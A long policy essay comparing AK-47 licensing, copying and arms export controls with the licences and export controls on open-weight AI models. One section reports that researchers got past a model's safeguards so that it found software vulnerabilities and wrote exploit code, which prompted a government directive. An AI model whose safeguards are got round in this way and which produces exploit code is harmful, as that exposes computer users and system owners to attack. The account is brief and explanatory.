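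In the same report, Izhmash's director put the factory's losses at $400 million to $500 million a year. If all 30 manufacturers had bought a licence at $6 million to $10 million each, Russia would have earned a one-time total of $180 million to $300 million. Royalties would have added to that, but the director's figure and the factory's $360 million estimate both seem to be based on counting every foreign rifle as a lost Russian sale.

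Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, later said that Russia and Bulgaria would resolve the problem of unlicensed production together, according to Army Technology. There seems to be no public record of a settlement. The Moscow Times' *Russia Takes Aim at Foreign AK-47 Fakers* (2015) reported that the Defence Ministry was still preparing legal claims against unlicensed makers. The United States had sanctioned the Russian manufacturer in 2014, and American gun owners bought copies from Bulgaria, Poland, Romania, Serbia and China instead. In 2018, when US Special Operations Command was looking into making Russian-designed machine guns, Rostec told the Americans to apply to Rosoboronexport and said that anything else would be theft, according to TASS.

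Russia has tried a different approach in India, where Rosoboronexport and the Kalashnikov company co-founded the joint venture that makes AK-203s for the Indian army, according to Rosoboronexport's *Indo-Russian joint venture delivers 35,000 AK-203s to Indian Army*. A part-owner can track how many rifles a factory makes and who receives them much more easily than a licensor abroad can. But this only works for new factories, because an existing manufacturer such as Arsenal has no need to sell Russia a share in its plant.

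### Revenue and misuse

In 2006 the United Nations held a conference to review its Programme of Action, an international plan against the illicit trade in small arms. Russia argued there that "illicit" manufacture should include manufacture without a licence or under an expired one. This definition would have put the Bulgarian state's old arsenal in the same category as a clandestine workshop. Mikhail Kalashnikov supported the proposal and said it would also help keep guns out of the wrong hands.

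Russia already had some support for its position. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their arms export controls, had agreed in 2002 that unlicensed manufacture of foreign small arms was inconsistent with its best-practice guidelines. But the country where the factory stands is responsible for investigating and prosecuting. A government that owns the factory, or depends on it for rifles and jobs, has little reason to do either. The year after the UN conference, the Small Arms Survey still found no universal rules that explicitly governed licensed production.

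The Survey disagrees with Kalashnikov that enforcing ownership would keep rifles out of the wrong hands. It accepts that enforcement could reduce the number of weapons made, but argues that this would do little to stop them from reaching dangerous users. Rifles made with the owner's permission reach such users too. FALs made under a Belgian licence, for instance, have ended up with organised criminals in Rio de Janeiro, and the Soviet Union, the rightful owner of the AK-47, gave it to rebels. The Survey favours direct government action against diversion, including export controls.

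Closing a few factories in the 2000s would probably not have left many buyers short, because there were so many surplus rifles. Closures would have mattered more in the mid-1950s, when very few factories could make the rifle and their owner could still have kept the number small.

### What model licences allow

Russia asserted its rights decades after sharing the rifle. AI developers can set their terms when they publish the weights, but most choose terms that leave them very little to enforce. MIT and Apache 2.0, the two most common open-source licences for models, let anyone use, change and redistribute a model for any purpose, provided they keep certain notices. Other developers write their own licences with an acceptable-use policy that lists what users must not do with the model. Meta's Llama licence is the best-known example.

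*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked the terms of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Longpre and colleagues instead measured each licence type's share of downloads.

| Terms | Share of downloads in 2025 (Longpre and colleagues) | Share of the top 500 models (Chae and colleagues) |
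|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 55.1% | 61.4% |
| Acceptable-use policy | 9.7% | 21.2% |
| No licence given | 31.2% | 15.0% |

The columns differ partly because a very popular model can account for a large share of downloads but counts only once among the 500 models. By either measure, at most about a fifth of the total comes with a list of forbidden uses.

In Longpre and colleagues' yearly figures, the share of downloads with no documented licence was 17.3 per cent up to 2022 and had risen to 31.2 per cent by 2025. The share under licences with use policies fell from 14.5 per cent in 2023 to 9.7 per cent in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Longpre and colleagues describe licences with use policies as the main replacement for open ones, but their figures don't really support this, because the larger change was towards no stated terms.

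Some developers want both a permissive licence and restrictions on use. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but has also published a usage policy. Chae and colleagues argue that the two conflict. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without limiting what people use the software for, gives a complete list of what a redistributor must do, and doesn't require anyone to accept the policy. A court would probably rule that the licence prevails. Alibaba doesn't mention the policy in Qwen's model cards or licence terms, so many users have presumably never seen it. Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the 500.

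### Whether anyone owns the weights

A licence permits something the owner could otherwise forbid. The Small Arms Survey points out that any production licence assumes the licensor owns intellectual property that the law protects, or could protect. The early Kalashnikov designs had no patent protection, and model weights may similarly lack legal protection.

Open-source licences rely on copyright, which covers human-written source code, but a training program produces model weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that weights are probably not eligible for copyright, because the law requires a human author and doesn't protect purely functional things. If this is right, people don't need the developer's permission to copy the weights, and breaking the licence does not infringe copyright. Chae and colleagues found no settled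 precedent in 2026. Meta's takedown notice over the leaked LLaMA model didn't settle the question, because GitHub complied without a court ruling.

Almost a third of downloads are of models with no licence, and it is unclear whether copyright covers weights. If it does, a person who downloads one of these models may have no right to use it. If it doesn't, they can do anything with it that other laws don't forbid.

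*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that weights could also qualify for the European sui generis right, which protects investment in a database without requiring creative authorship. But it argues that weights can count as a copy or derivative of the works used in training, so a developer that sued a user might then face claims from the owners of those works.

A developer without copyright in the weights can still try to rely on contract. People who click "accept" on a download page may have made a contract with the developer, regardless of who owns the weights. Hugging Face lets developers require this step, and Meta does so for Llama, but models that required it accounted for only about 3.6 per cent of downloads in 2025. US courts are generally reluctant to enforce terms that a website links to without making sure that users know about them.

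A contract also binds only the people who made it. Someone who gets a compressed copy of Llama from a redistributor, perhaps with the original terms missing, has never dealt with Meta. Some US courts will not enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright law lets anyone copy, even against someone who clicked "accept". Henderson and Lemley think terms against building a competing model are even weaker than terms against harmful use, because competition law may also bar them.

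If a court did accept a developer's claim, it could award damages or order the user to stop. Henderson and Lemley found that, as of December 2024, no developer had asked a court for either, though someone may have done so since. Developers had plenty of opportunities. For example, licences for Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, prohibit harassment and exploitation, yet people have widely used the models to make sexual images of others without their consent. Some of the companies that write these licences are among the richest in the world, so legal fees are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Developers probably doubted they would win, and a loss would have shown everyone that their terms were unenforceable.

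Lawmakers have nevertheless started to rely on these licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires covered companies to mark AI-generated content with a hidden disclosure, and their licences must require licensees to keep that feature working. A company that learns a licensee has removed it has 96 hours to revoke the licence. The company can also cut off access to a hosted model, but if the licensee has downloaded the weights, revocation changes only the licensee's legal position and does not stop the model from running.

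### Llama and the Chinese military

In March 2024, Meta told the US government that its acceptable-use policy was one of the ways it dealt with high-risk uses of Llama 2. In June, six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a version of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned for military use. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army.

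Reuters found and reported on the paper that November, in a story Dawn published as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The researchers had started from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and wanted a tool that could process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Llama's terms prohibited military use and espionage. Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, called any use by the Chinese army "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Reuters noted that Meta had limited ways of enforcing the policy because the model was public.

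ChatBIT may not have been important. The researchers trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta vice-president called "a drop in the ocean". They said it outperformed some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as ChatGPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone was using it. A Meta spokesperson said that one outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. That is a fair point about the military balance, but a poor defence of Meta's policy, because the policy was supposed to apply to outdated models too.

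Reuters also found a paper by two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft manufacturer who had used Llama 2 for work on airborne electronic warfare, and another on its use in policing. All these uses became known because the people responsible published academic papers about them. If an army chose not to publish, Meta would have no other obvious way to find out that it was using Llama.

*ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, an international-studies school in Singapore, treats the case as evidence that regulation has fallen behind. It adds that Meta changed its policy in the same month as the Reuters story to allow US government agencies to use its models. Meta was free to do that, as Moscow had been free to approve some exports and refuse others. But a use policy that a company can rewrite to suit its own government is at least as much a commercial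 and political document as a safety measure.

### Whom the owner can reach

An owner has a reasonable chance of enforcing an agreement against a large, visible organisation that signed it. Jenzen-Jones describes the case of Bofors, a Swedish company that licensed an anti-aircraft gun to the US Navy in 1941. The Navy's negotiators had the words "for United States Forces only" changed to "for United States use", and its lawyers decided that this allowed the Navy to pass guns on to allies. Bofors sued, and in 1957 a court ordered the United States to pay. The allies had used the guns in the war long before then, so the judgment gave Bofors no control over where they went.

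The clauses of the Llama licence also differ in how easily Meta can enforce them. Services with more than 700 million users need Meta's permission, a requirement that affects only a handful of companies. Meta knows who they are, they have legal departments, and they would find it hard to hide their use of the model in a popular product. They would probably negotiate rather than risk a court ruling on copyright in weights. The ban on military use applies to everyone, including foreign armies that Meta could not realistically sue.

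An owner that can identify a copier also needs a court with power over the copier, or something the copier wants. Russia has always known where the Bulgarian and Chinese factories are, and Heckler & Koch knew which ministry was making Mexico's G36 lookalike. Russia could offer former licensees better relations and newer technology, which may be why they were willing to discuss royalties. A model developer could offer a hosting company early access to its next model, but it has nothing similar to offer an anonymous user.

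Chae and colleagues want developers to write licences specifically for open weights, with a standard use policy built in. This would remove the conflict with Apache 2.0 and make the terms harder to miss, but it would not settle who owns the weights or help developers find people who ignore the terms. Henderson and Lemley are wary of stronger private terms because companies could also use them to obstruct safety research and competition. They think legislatures should decide which uses of AI are illegal. The Small Arms Survey similarly argues for acting against diversion, which would direct the law at the harm and leave the owner's rights as a separate matter.

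San Francisco's city attorney took roughly this approach in August 2024 when he sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's law on unfair business practices, so the city did not need to own the models or prove a breach of licence. The websites were relatively easy to find because they had to attract customers. A developer or a city attorney is unlikely to learn of someone who makes such images on a home computer and keeps them private.

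## How arms export controls affected the rifle's spread

Export controls let governments restrict who buys rifles, which royalties did not let Russia do. They legally require government permission before goods or technology go to foreign recipients, whoever owns the design. The Soviet Union had a similar power through the veto it kept over its licensees' exports. The main international agreements on small arms date from 2000 and later, when foreign factories had already been making the rifle for more than forty years.

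### National licences

All these agreements rely on governments to license exports. A company applies for permission, and officials consider who will receive the weapons and how the recipients are likely to use them. According to Small Arms Survey, best practice is to treat drawings, machinery and training like finished guns, so a government that would refuse to sell rifles to a country should also refuse to let a company teach that country to make them.

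Governments did not always block arms deals with countries that were at war or close to it. In the 1990s, the German firm Heckler & Koch won a contract connected with replacing 350,000 Turkish army rifles while Turkey was fighting Kurdish rebels. German policy was generally against arming countries at war, but the government only delayed its approval. A French company licensed a pistol to the Yugoslav arms maker Zastava in 1991, as Yugoslavia was sliding into civil war.

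The procedures also had gaps. When the Survey reviewed them in 2007, the US State Department had to authorise production agreements, but Congress heard only about those worth more than $50 million, and most small-arms agreements are worth less. Britain required a licence for technology "necessary" to make military equipment, so a narrow reading of that word could exempt general-purpose machinery.

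### The agreements

In the small-arms document of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE, 2000), governments agreed to license manufacturers and to mark every weapon made after June 2001 with its maker, country, year and serial number. They also agreed to avoid exports that carried a clear risk of repression, diversion or a longer war, and to try to write the same criteria into production licences for factories abroad.

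The OSCE's terms on retransfer were weaker than the old Soviet ones. The Soviet Union had required its licensees to ask for consent before passing weapons on. Under the OSCE's terms, governments would only encourage contracts that required a buyer to notify the original exporter before a retransfer.

In July 2001 governments meeting in New York agreed on the United Nations' *Programme of Action to Prevent, Combat and Eradicate the Illicit Trade* (2001). Its central commitment was to have adequate laws controlling the production, export, import, transit and retransfer of small arms. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Fall 2001 Update* (2001), the United States and China opposed broader terms and wanted to concentrate on the black market. The other delegates gave way to save the rest of the draft. Small Arms Survey (2002) reported that Human Rights Watch called the result a "Program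 of Inaction". The narrow focus seriously limited what the programme could do about the Kalashnikov, because state factories had made most of the rifles legally under their own countries' laws.

The Wassenaar guidelines of December 2002 came closest to dealing with copying. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), members objected to unlicensed manufacture and agreed to avoid exports where they saw a clear risk that the recipient would copy the weapon without a licence. The Acronym Institute's *Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Meeting, Vienna, December 11-12* (2002) lists Russia, Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania among the 33 members at the time. Bulgaria had therefore endorsed the guidelines a few months before its factory won the Iraqi contract that annoyed Moscow. China, which was not a member, was the maker in 17 of the 51 cases of unlicensed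 production that the Small Arms Survey counted in 2006.

The UN General Assembly adopted the *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* in December 2005 to help investigators find where a weapon left the legal trade. The draft required governments to mark weapons, answer tracing requests, and keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and trade records for at least 20, according to Scoop's *Illicit Weapons Report Gives Guidelines On Tracing*. The instrument is a political commitment with no legal force. Small Arms Survey (2006) found many states slow to prepare for it, and UNIDIR's *The International Tracing Instrument* later found that problems with identification, marking and records had kept it from working fully.

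The Arms Trade Treaty, unlike the agreements before it, is legally binding. The General Assembly adopted it in April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, and it came into force in December 2014, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Treaty status*. Its members must regulate their trade in conventional arms, work to prevent diversion, and report on their laws and their trade.

*Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026) lists 118 parties to the Arms Trade Treaty as of August 2026, and 25 countries that had signed but not ratified it. The parties include 93 per cent of European states but only 23 per cent of Asian ones. Russia has never joined. The treaty gained only seven parties in five years, according to Wilton Park's *Universalisation* (2026).

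Many parties report late or not at all. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, found that 94 of the 116 governments required to describe their control systems had done so, and 23 of those reports were not public. Only 61 per cent of the governments that owed a report on their 2025 trade had sent one by late August, almost three months after the deadline.

No public evaluation seems to have measured how many rifles any of these agreements kept from dangerous buyers. Small Arms Survey's *Small Arms Control Measures and ATT* notes that control often fails where one state's jurisdiction ends and another's begins. Rifle prices are the best place to look for evidence that controls had any effect.

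### Killicoat's price study

If controls make rifles harder to get, rifles should cost more. Killicoat tested this in his study for the Small Arms Survey, using prices for non-government buyers between 1986 and 2005. He divided those years into four five-year periods and found 326 of a possible 742 prices, each for one country in one period. The prices came from 115 countries and averaged $471.

| Region | Average price | Lowest | Highest |
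|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | $156 | $12 | $500 |
| Former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe | $303 | $50 | $1,200 |
| Americas | $520 | $25 | $2,400 |
| Asia | $631 | $40 | $6,000 |
| Middle East | $869 | $150 | $3,000 |
| Western Europe | $927 | $225 | $1,500 |

The lowest price was in Angola in the early 1990s and the highest in Japan in the late 1990s. The study's figures are slightly inconsistent. The averages for the four periods give the overall figure of $471, but the regional averages, weighted by number of observations, give $495, and an annexe gives $511 from 334 observations. By any of these figures, a rifle in Africa cost about a third of the world average.

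Killicoat used a simple model of supply and demand. Leaving out the constants:

Quantity demanded = −bP + cI + dM

Quantity supplied = fP − gR − hS

P is the price, I is buyers' income, M is their motivation to buy, R is the strength of regulation and S is the other costs of supplying a rifle. The small letters are positive numbers. The market price is the one at which the two quantities are equal:

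P = (cI + dM + gR + hS) / (b + f)

In the model, stricter regulation should therefore raise the price of rifles and reduce the number traded. Killicoat could test only the price equation because nobody had figures for the number traded. He used a panel regression, which compares countries with one another and over time while holding other measured factors constant.

Prices were higher in countries with more effective governments, as measured by a World Bank rating of how competent the bureaucracy is. The rating runs from about −2.3 to 2.4, and each extra point was associated with a price $136 to $216 higher, depending on which other factors Killicoat included. Prices also rose with distance from Moscow, which he used as a rough measure of transport costs. Prices were lower in countries with past civil wars, where many guns were left over.

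Military spending in neighbouring countries also lowered the rifle's price. Killicoat attributes this to some governments passing weapons to rebels next door, and to soldiers selling weapons or losing them in raids. Surprisingly, he found no clear effect from a country's own military spending, even though its own soldiers can also sell or lose weapons.

Even after these adjustments, a rifle in an African country cost about $200 less than the world average. Killicoat attributes most of this discount to porous borders, which let sellers move rifles to wherever demand is high.

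Killicoat's measures of motivation, including murder rates, the share of young men in the population, economic downturns and the start of a civil war, failed to predict the rifle's price. A rating of law and order also failed to predict it, which counts against the argument about enforcement. Killicoat suggests that people in lawless places buy more guns to protect themselves, which would push the price back up.

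### The Soviet collapse

Killicoat found that the end of the Soviet Union had no statistically significant effect on Kalashnikov prices in 1991–95, though many people believe it flooded the world with cheap rifles. He argues that the rifles had already been reaching the second-hand market throughout the cold war, whatever the politics of the government that first received them.

Killicoat's estimate is only weak evidence that the Soviet collapse lowered the rifle's price. He estimates a fall of about $41, with a standard error of $30, so the data are compatible with a fall of $100 or with no fall at all. He had only 45 prices from before the collapse. *Weaponomics* (Killicoat 2007) draws the more cautious conclusion that the collapse affected prices less than people generally believe, which seems about right.

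### Cheap rifles and civil war

Killicoat added rifle prices to an existing statistical model of civil war. Cheaper rifles were associated with a higher risk of war, and he estimated that a 10 per cent rise in the average world price would lower the risk by about 0.5 per cent. Causation might also run the other way, since war can make guns cheaper, but he reports that the result held when he used several statistical methods to separate the two effects.

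The effect is small. Civil wars began in about 6 per cent of the country-periods in Killicoat's data. His estimate could mean that a 10 per cent price rise lowers this risk by 0.5 per cent of its value, from 6 per cent to 5.97 per cent, or by half a percentage point, to 5.5 per cent. He compares the effect to that of a 0.5 per cent rise in income per person, which suggests the first reading.

### How far to trust the prices

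Killicoat calls his work preliminary. More than half of his prices came from an archive of reports about the black market, and journalists may prefer to report extreme prices. He could check consistency only in the 22 cases where he had several prices for the same country and period. Those prices differed by less than 30 per cent on average, which is somewhat reassuring.

Probably fewer than 326 of the prices are independent. India and Bangladesh have identical prices in all three periods for which they have data ($982, $1,080 and $1,200), and Cuba and Grenada match in all four periods. The same quote seems to have sometimes been used for two countries.

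Killicoat uses location in Africa as a crude substitute for porous borders. African countries differ from others in many ways, and the estimated African price discount would include the effects of any differences that Killicoat did not measure. The price tables also list Egypt, Ethiopia and Ghana under Asia. The regressions use between 187 and 265 observations and explain at most 18 per cent of the variation in prices.

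Killicoat's study is limited as evidence about export controls, mainly because it measured how effective the bureaucracy was in the buyer's country. An effective bureaucracy may police its own gun market well, but that is little evidence of whether a government elsewhere refused an export licence. His data also stop in 2005, before the tracing instrument could have had any effect and eight years before the vote on the Arms Trade Treaty. The study supports the idea that enforcement raises prices, but it can't show that the international agreements raised them.

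### Prices from the dealers

The Small Arms Survey's *Price Watch* recorded the prices that arms dealers in Lebanon, Pakistan and Somalia quoted to its contacts there between February 2011 and September 2012. Local sources in all three countries said that prices rose when the authorities closed markets or went after dealers. Sources in Lebanon and Pakistan said that prices also rose when border controls tightened.

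In Mogadishu, the Somali capital, a Kalashnikov cost $450 in July 2011. The next month, government and African Union troops drove the Islamist group Al Shabaab out of most of the city and took over the city's main arms market, and the dealers went underground. By December the price had doubled to $900. It is hard to attribute the whole increase to the crackdown, because clan leaders were rearming around the same time, while fleeing fighters were selling their guns.

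Demand can easily outweigh the effect of an export control. In Lebanon, the rifle's price rose from $975 in February 2011 to $1,925 in November as war spread in neighbouring Syria. The correlation with the number of deaths in Syria was 0.81 for weapons prices in Lebanon and 0.93 for ammunition prices (1 would be a perfect match). Killicoat may have missed this effect because he worked with five-year periods.

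Price figures that cover several years can miss large changes, as they do for Iraq. Killicoat's table gives a single figure of $150 for Iraq in 2001–05. Chivers and Killicoat report in the Small Arms Survey that a Kalashnikov there cost $80 to $150 before the 2003 invasion and $50 to $80 after the army collapsed and people looted its stores. By 2006 an ordinary one cost $400 to $800. They thought only foreign military control was keeping sellers in neighbouring countries from meeting the demand, and they expected prices to fall once the troops left.

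The dealers' prices come from only a few informants, whose explanations nobody tested, and the name "Kalashnikov" covers very different rifles. In Pakistan in September 2012, for example, a second-hand rifle sold as Russian cost about $760 and a new one almost $1,900.

Some of the supply came from the forces meant to restore order. Somali government soldiers reportedly sold ammunition because they had not been paid, and African Union troops exchanged it for mobile phone credit. An export licence can do little to prevent this, since a government may be a lawful recipient and still have soldiers who sell what it gives them.

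### The missile comparison

Governments have controlled shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles much more tightly than rifles. One person can carry such a missile and shoot down an airliner with it. This threat kept the missiles a high priority in international arms control in 2004, according to Small Arms Survey (2005).

The Wassenaar Arrangement's rules for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, adopted in 2000 and tightened in 2003 and 2007, require senior officials to approve each export and allow sales only to governments or their authorised agents. The buyer must promise not to re-export the missiles without consent. It should also count them every month and, where the design permits, store them apart from their firing mechanisms. For rifles, members agreed only to notify the original exporter before re-export, as far as possible.

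The missiles have spread much less. Apart from Russia, only China, France, Sweden and the United States owned the technology in the Small Arms Survey's 2006 count, and they had passed it to just six other countries. Strict rules are only part of the reason, because such missiles are also slow and expensive to develop and hard to copy. Few countries could have made them even without any rules.

The Soviet-designed missiles help to separate the two explanations. They were also difficult to make, yet six of Moscow's former licensees were still making them, and one of these, China, appears to have licensed its version to Pakistan. The difficulty protected the technology only until Moscow taught other countries how to make it, and rules written in 2000 could not take back that knowledge. Rifles were easier to copy, and Moscow had taught more countries to make them, so later controls could do even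 less to limit their spread.

### Getting around a control

After American sanctions shut out Russian-made Kalashnikovs in 2014, buyers could still turn to foreign copies, and in 2015 a company called Kalashnikov USA announced that it would sell American-made versions. It had no ownership connection with the Russian manufacturer, but some people suspected other ties, and a member of Congress called for an investigation in 2018. By 2020 it was selling a copy of the AK-103, the model Russia had licensed to Venezuela. It filed for bankruptcy in 2024.

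Washington imposed the sanctions in response to Russia's intervention in Ukraine and aimed them at the Russian defence sector, not at American gun owners. The Russian factory lost legal access to an important market, while its customers found other suppliers. Calling the sanctions a failed control would be misleading, because a control on one producer can hurt that producer without making the product scarce.

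Kalashnikov replicas from Pakistan's craft workshops are another substitute. In the markets that Small Arms Survey monitored, they averaged $148, about an eighth of the price of a factory-made rifle. Between February and November 2011, the price of factory-made rifles rose from 90,000 to 107,500 rupees, while the price of replicas fell from 18,500 to 11,500. A buyer who could no longer afford an import could still get a replica, though nobody seems to have tested how well the replicas work.

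### In what sense the controls failed

Export controls did not stop other countries from making the rifle, and for the most part were not designed to. The tracing instrument explicitly leaves governments free to make and transfer weapons, and the Wassenaar clause against unlicensed production relied on governments to act against their own factories. By then the factories already had the know-how, and the Soviet Union, the one government that could have withheld it in the 1950s, had chosen to share it.

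Export controls have a better record on price and access. A Chinese factory could make a copy of the AK-47 for about $40, yet people in countries with capable governments often paid many times that for a rifle. Higher incomes explain some of the difference, and enforcement very probably explains some of the rest. A higher price won't stop a wealthy buyer or a rebel group with a foreign sponsor, but it can reduce how many guns people buy when they have to pay for their own.

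Export controls can raise the price of a rifle because someone has to supply each additional one and someone has to risk moving it. People can copy a published model file without a smuggler, so controls can't raise its price in the same way.

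## Export controls on model weights

American export law mostly doesn't control published model files. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. But eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the section that defines publication, exempts technology and software once the public can get them "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Putting them in an open library or on a public website is enough.

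Exempting published information from export controls makes sense for most knowledge, because requiring a licence for something any foreigner could read in a library would achieve little and would hinder science. For an AI developer, though, the exemption can mean needing permission to send model weights to one customer abroad but not to release them to everyone.

The wording about restrictions is a problem for some open-weight models, because licences such as Llama's put conditions on people who pass the model on. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's briefing, notes that the exclusion depends on the terms of a model's licence. A developer that keeps some control over its model could therefore have a weaker claim to the exclusion than one that keeps none.

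The regulations control some files even when they are published. These include encryption software that does not meet separate conditions and files posted online that a machine tool or 3D printer could use directly to make a firearm. The government added the firearm rule in 2020. American law is therefore stricter about posting a file for making a gun than about posting the weights of a frontier model. Officials could write a similar rule for weights, so leaving published weights uncontrolled is a policy choice.

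### The encryption dispute

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War it was mainly a tool of armies and spies, and American law classified encryption software as a munition. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

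That November, the government moved encryption software from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list but didn't treat it like other published information. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still excluded encryption source code from the official guidance on publication. People could freely export a printed book of the code but needed a licence to send the same code on a disk.

Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that source code could be protected speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in January 2000. In October the Bureau of Export Administration (2000), then the Commerce Department's export-control agency, revised the rules again,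 including how they treated source code.

The exclusion for published information already existed, and these disputes were about whether the government could keep one kind of file out of it.

Encryption is in several ways a closer precedent for model weights than the rifle. An encryption program is a file, as a model's weights are. Private programmers wanted to publish encryption programs and their own government tried to stop them, whereas the Soviet government chose to share the AK-47. Foreign buyers could also turn to other suppliers. William Reinsch, who ran American export controls during the encryption dispute, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that encryption was among the technologies where strict controls pushed buyers to do so.

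Programmers can read source code and learn from it, which helped persuade judges that it was speech, but nobody reads a trillion model weights that way. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

Encryption and AI models also differ in the harm they could do. Officials in the 1990s worried mostly about losing the ability to read other people's messages, and encryption also protected banks and shoppers. A model's help in making a biological weapon would have no such benefit. The encryption dispute is good evidence that controls on files are hard to enforce and to defend in court, but it is much weaker evidence on whether giving up those controls would be safe for AI.

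### The 2025 rule on closed weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration put model weights on the export-control list for the first time, under the code ECCN 4E091. The rule applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (single calculations), including any later fine-tuning. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, with an exception for companies based in certain allied countries. Officials would normally have refused applications from exporters outside that exception. The administration also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies had trained on chips subject to American export controls.

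According to WilmerHale, the rule exempted published weights and closed models built from them with only a modest amount of extra training. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the published model that used the most.

Under that last exclusion, one open release could have freed many closed models from control. If a laboratory had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the rule would no longer have covered a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. The reasoning is sound, since there is little point in withholding a model weaker than one people can download. But counting operations is a crude way to compare models, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing.

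The rule restricted nobody at first, because the Commerce Department knew of no existing model that met its criteria. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also promised that the rule would not inhibit the publication of weights "in any way". *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this left most open development outside the controls. A company likely to be refused permission to send its weights to a Brazilian firm could have published them worldwide without asking.

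The rule is less paradoxical if its purpose was to stop rivals from getting weights that American companies wanted to keep private. It would then have supported a company's decision to stay closed while leaving that decision to the company. No one knows whether the rule would have worked, because the Trump administration never enforced it. The administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it only in November 2026.

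### The directive of June 2026

The first use of export controls on a frontier model involved a hosted one. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use with strong safeguards. It also gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreign nationals inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

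The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, wrote code showing how to exploit it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described this as making a cyber weapon operable. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security later told Congress that the order reflected the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global reported.

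Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. The company tried other models on the same vulnerabilities, and less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the directive kept foreigners from an ability that a Chinese company was already offering them.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without a public rule. It had used such letters fairly often to block chip sales to China. But those letters usually concerned particular customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

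Rozenshtein thinks export law fits weights better than it fits access to a running model. Sending someone the weights transfers the technology itself, while a person who uses a hosted model never receives them. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted existing law was enough. A control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

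The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the letter, which also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and agencies regained access. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

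By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The directive was clumsy, but it got results because Anthropic could still switch off access and repair the safeguards.

Neither would have been true of an open-weight model, as Microsoft's attempt to withdraw WizardLM-2 showed.

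### Barring American firms from Chinese models

Export law mainly restricts what leaves the country, so Washington would need other powers to keep American companies from using Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Axios reported that the administration had considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation.

The debate did not divide neatly between companies with open models and companies with closed ones. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as favouring greater scrutiny of open weights. Sacks and other critics warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Within five days OpenAI had signed the industry letter against restrictions, but Anthropic hadn't. OpenAI's positions may be consistent, since a company can want tests for open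 models and still oppose a ban.

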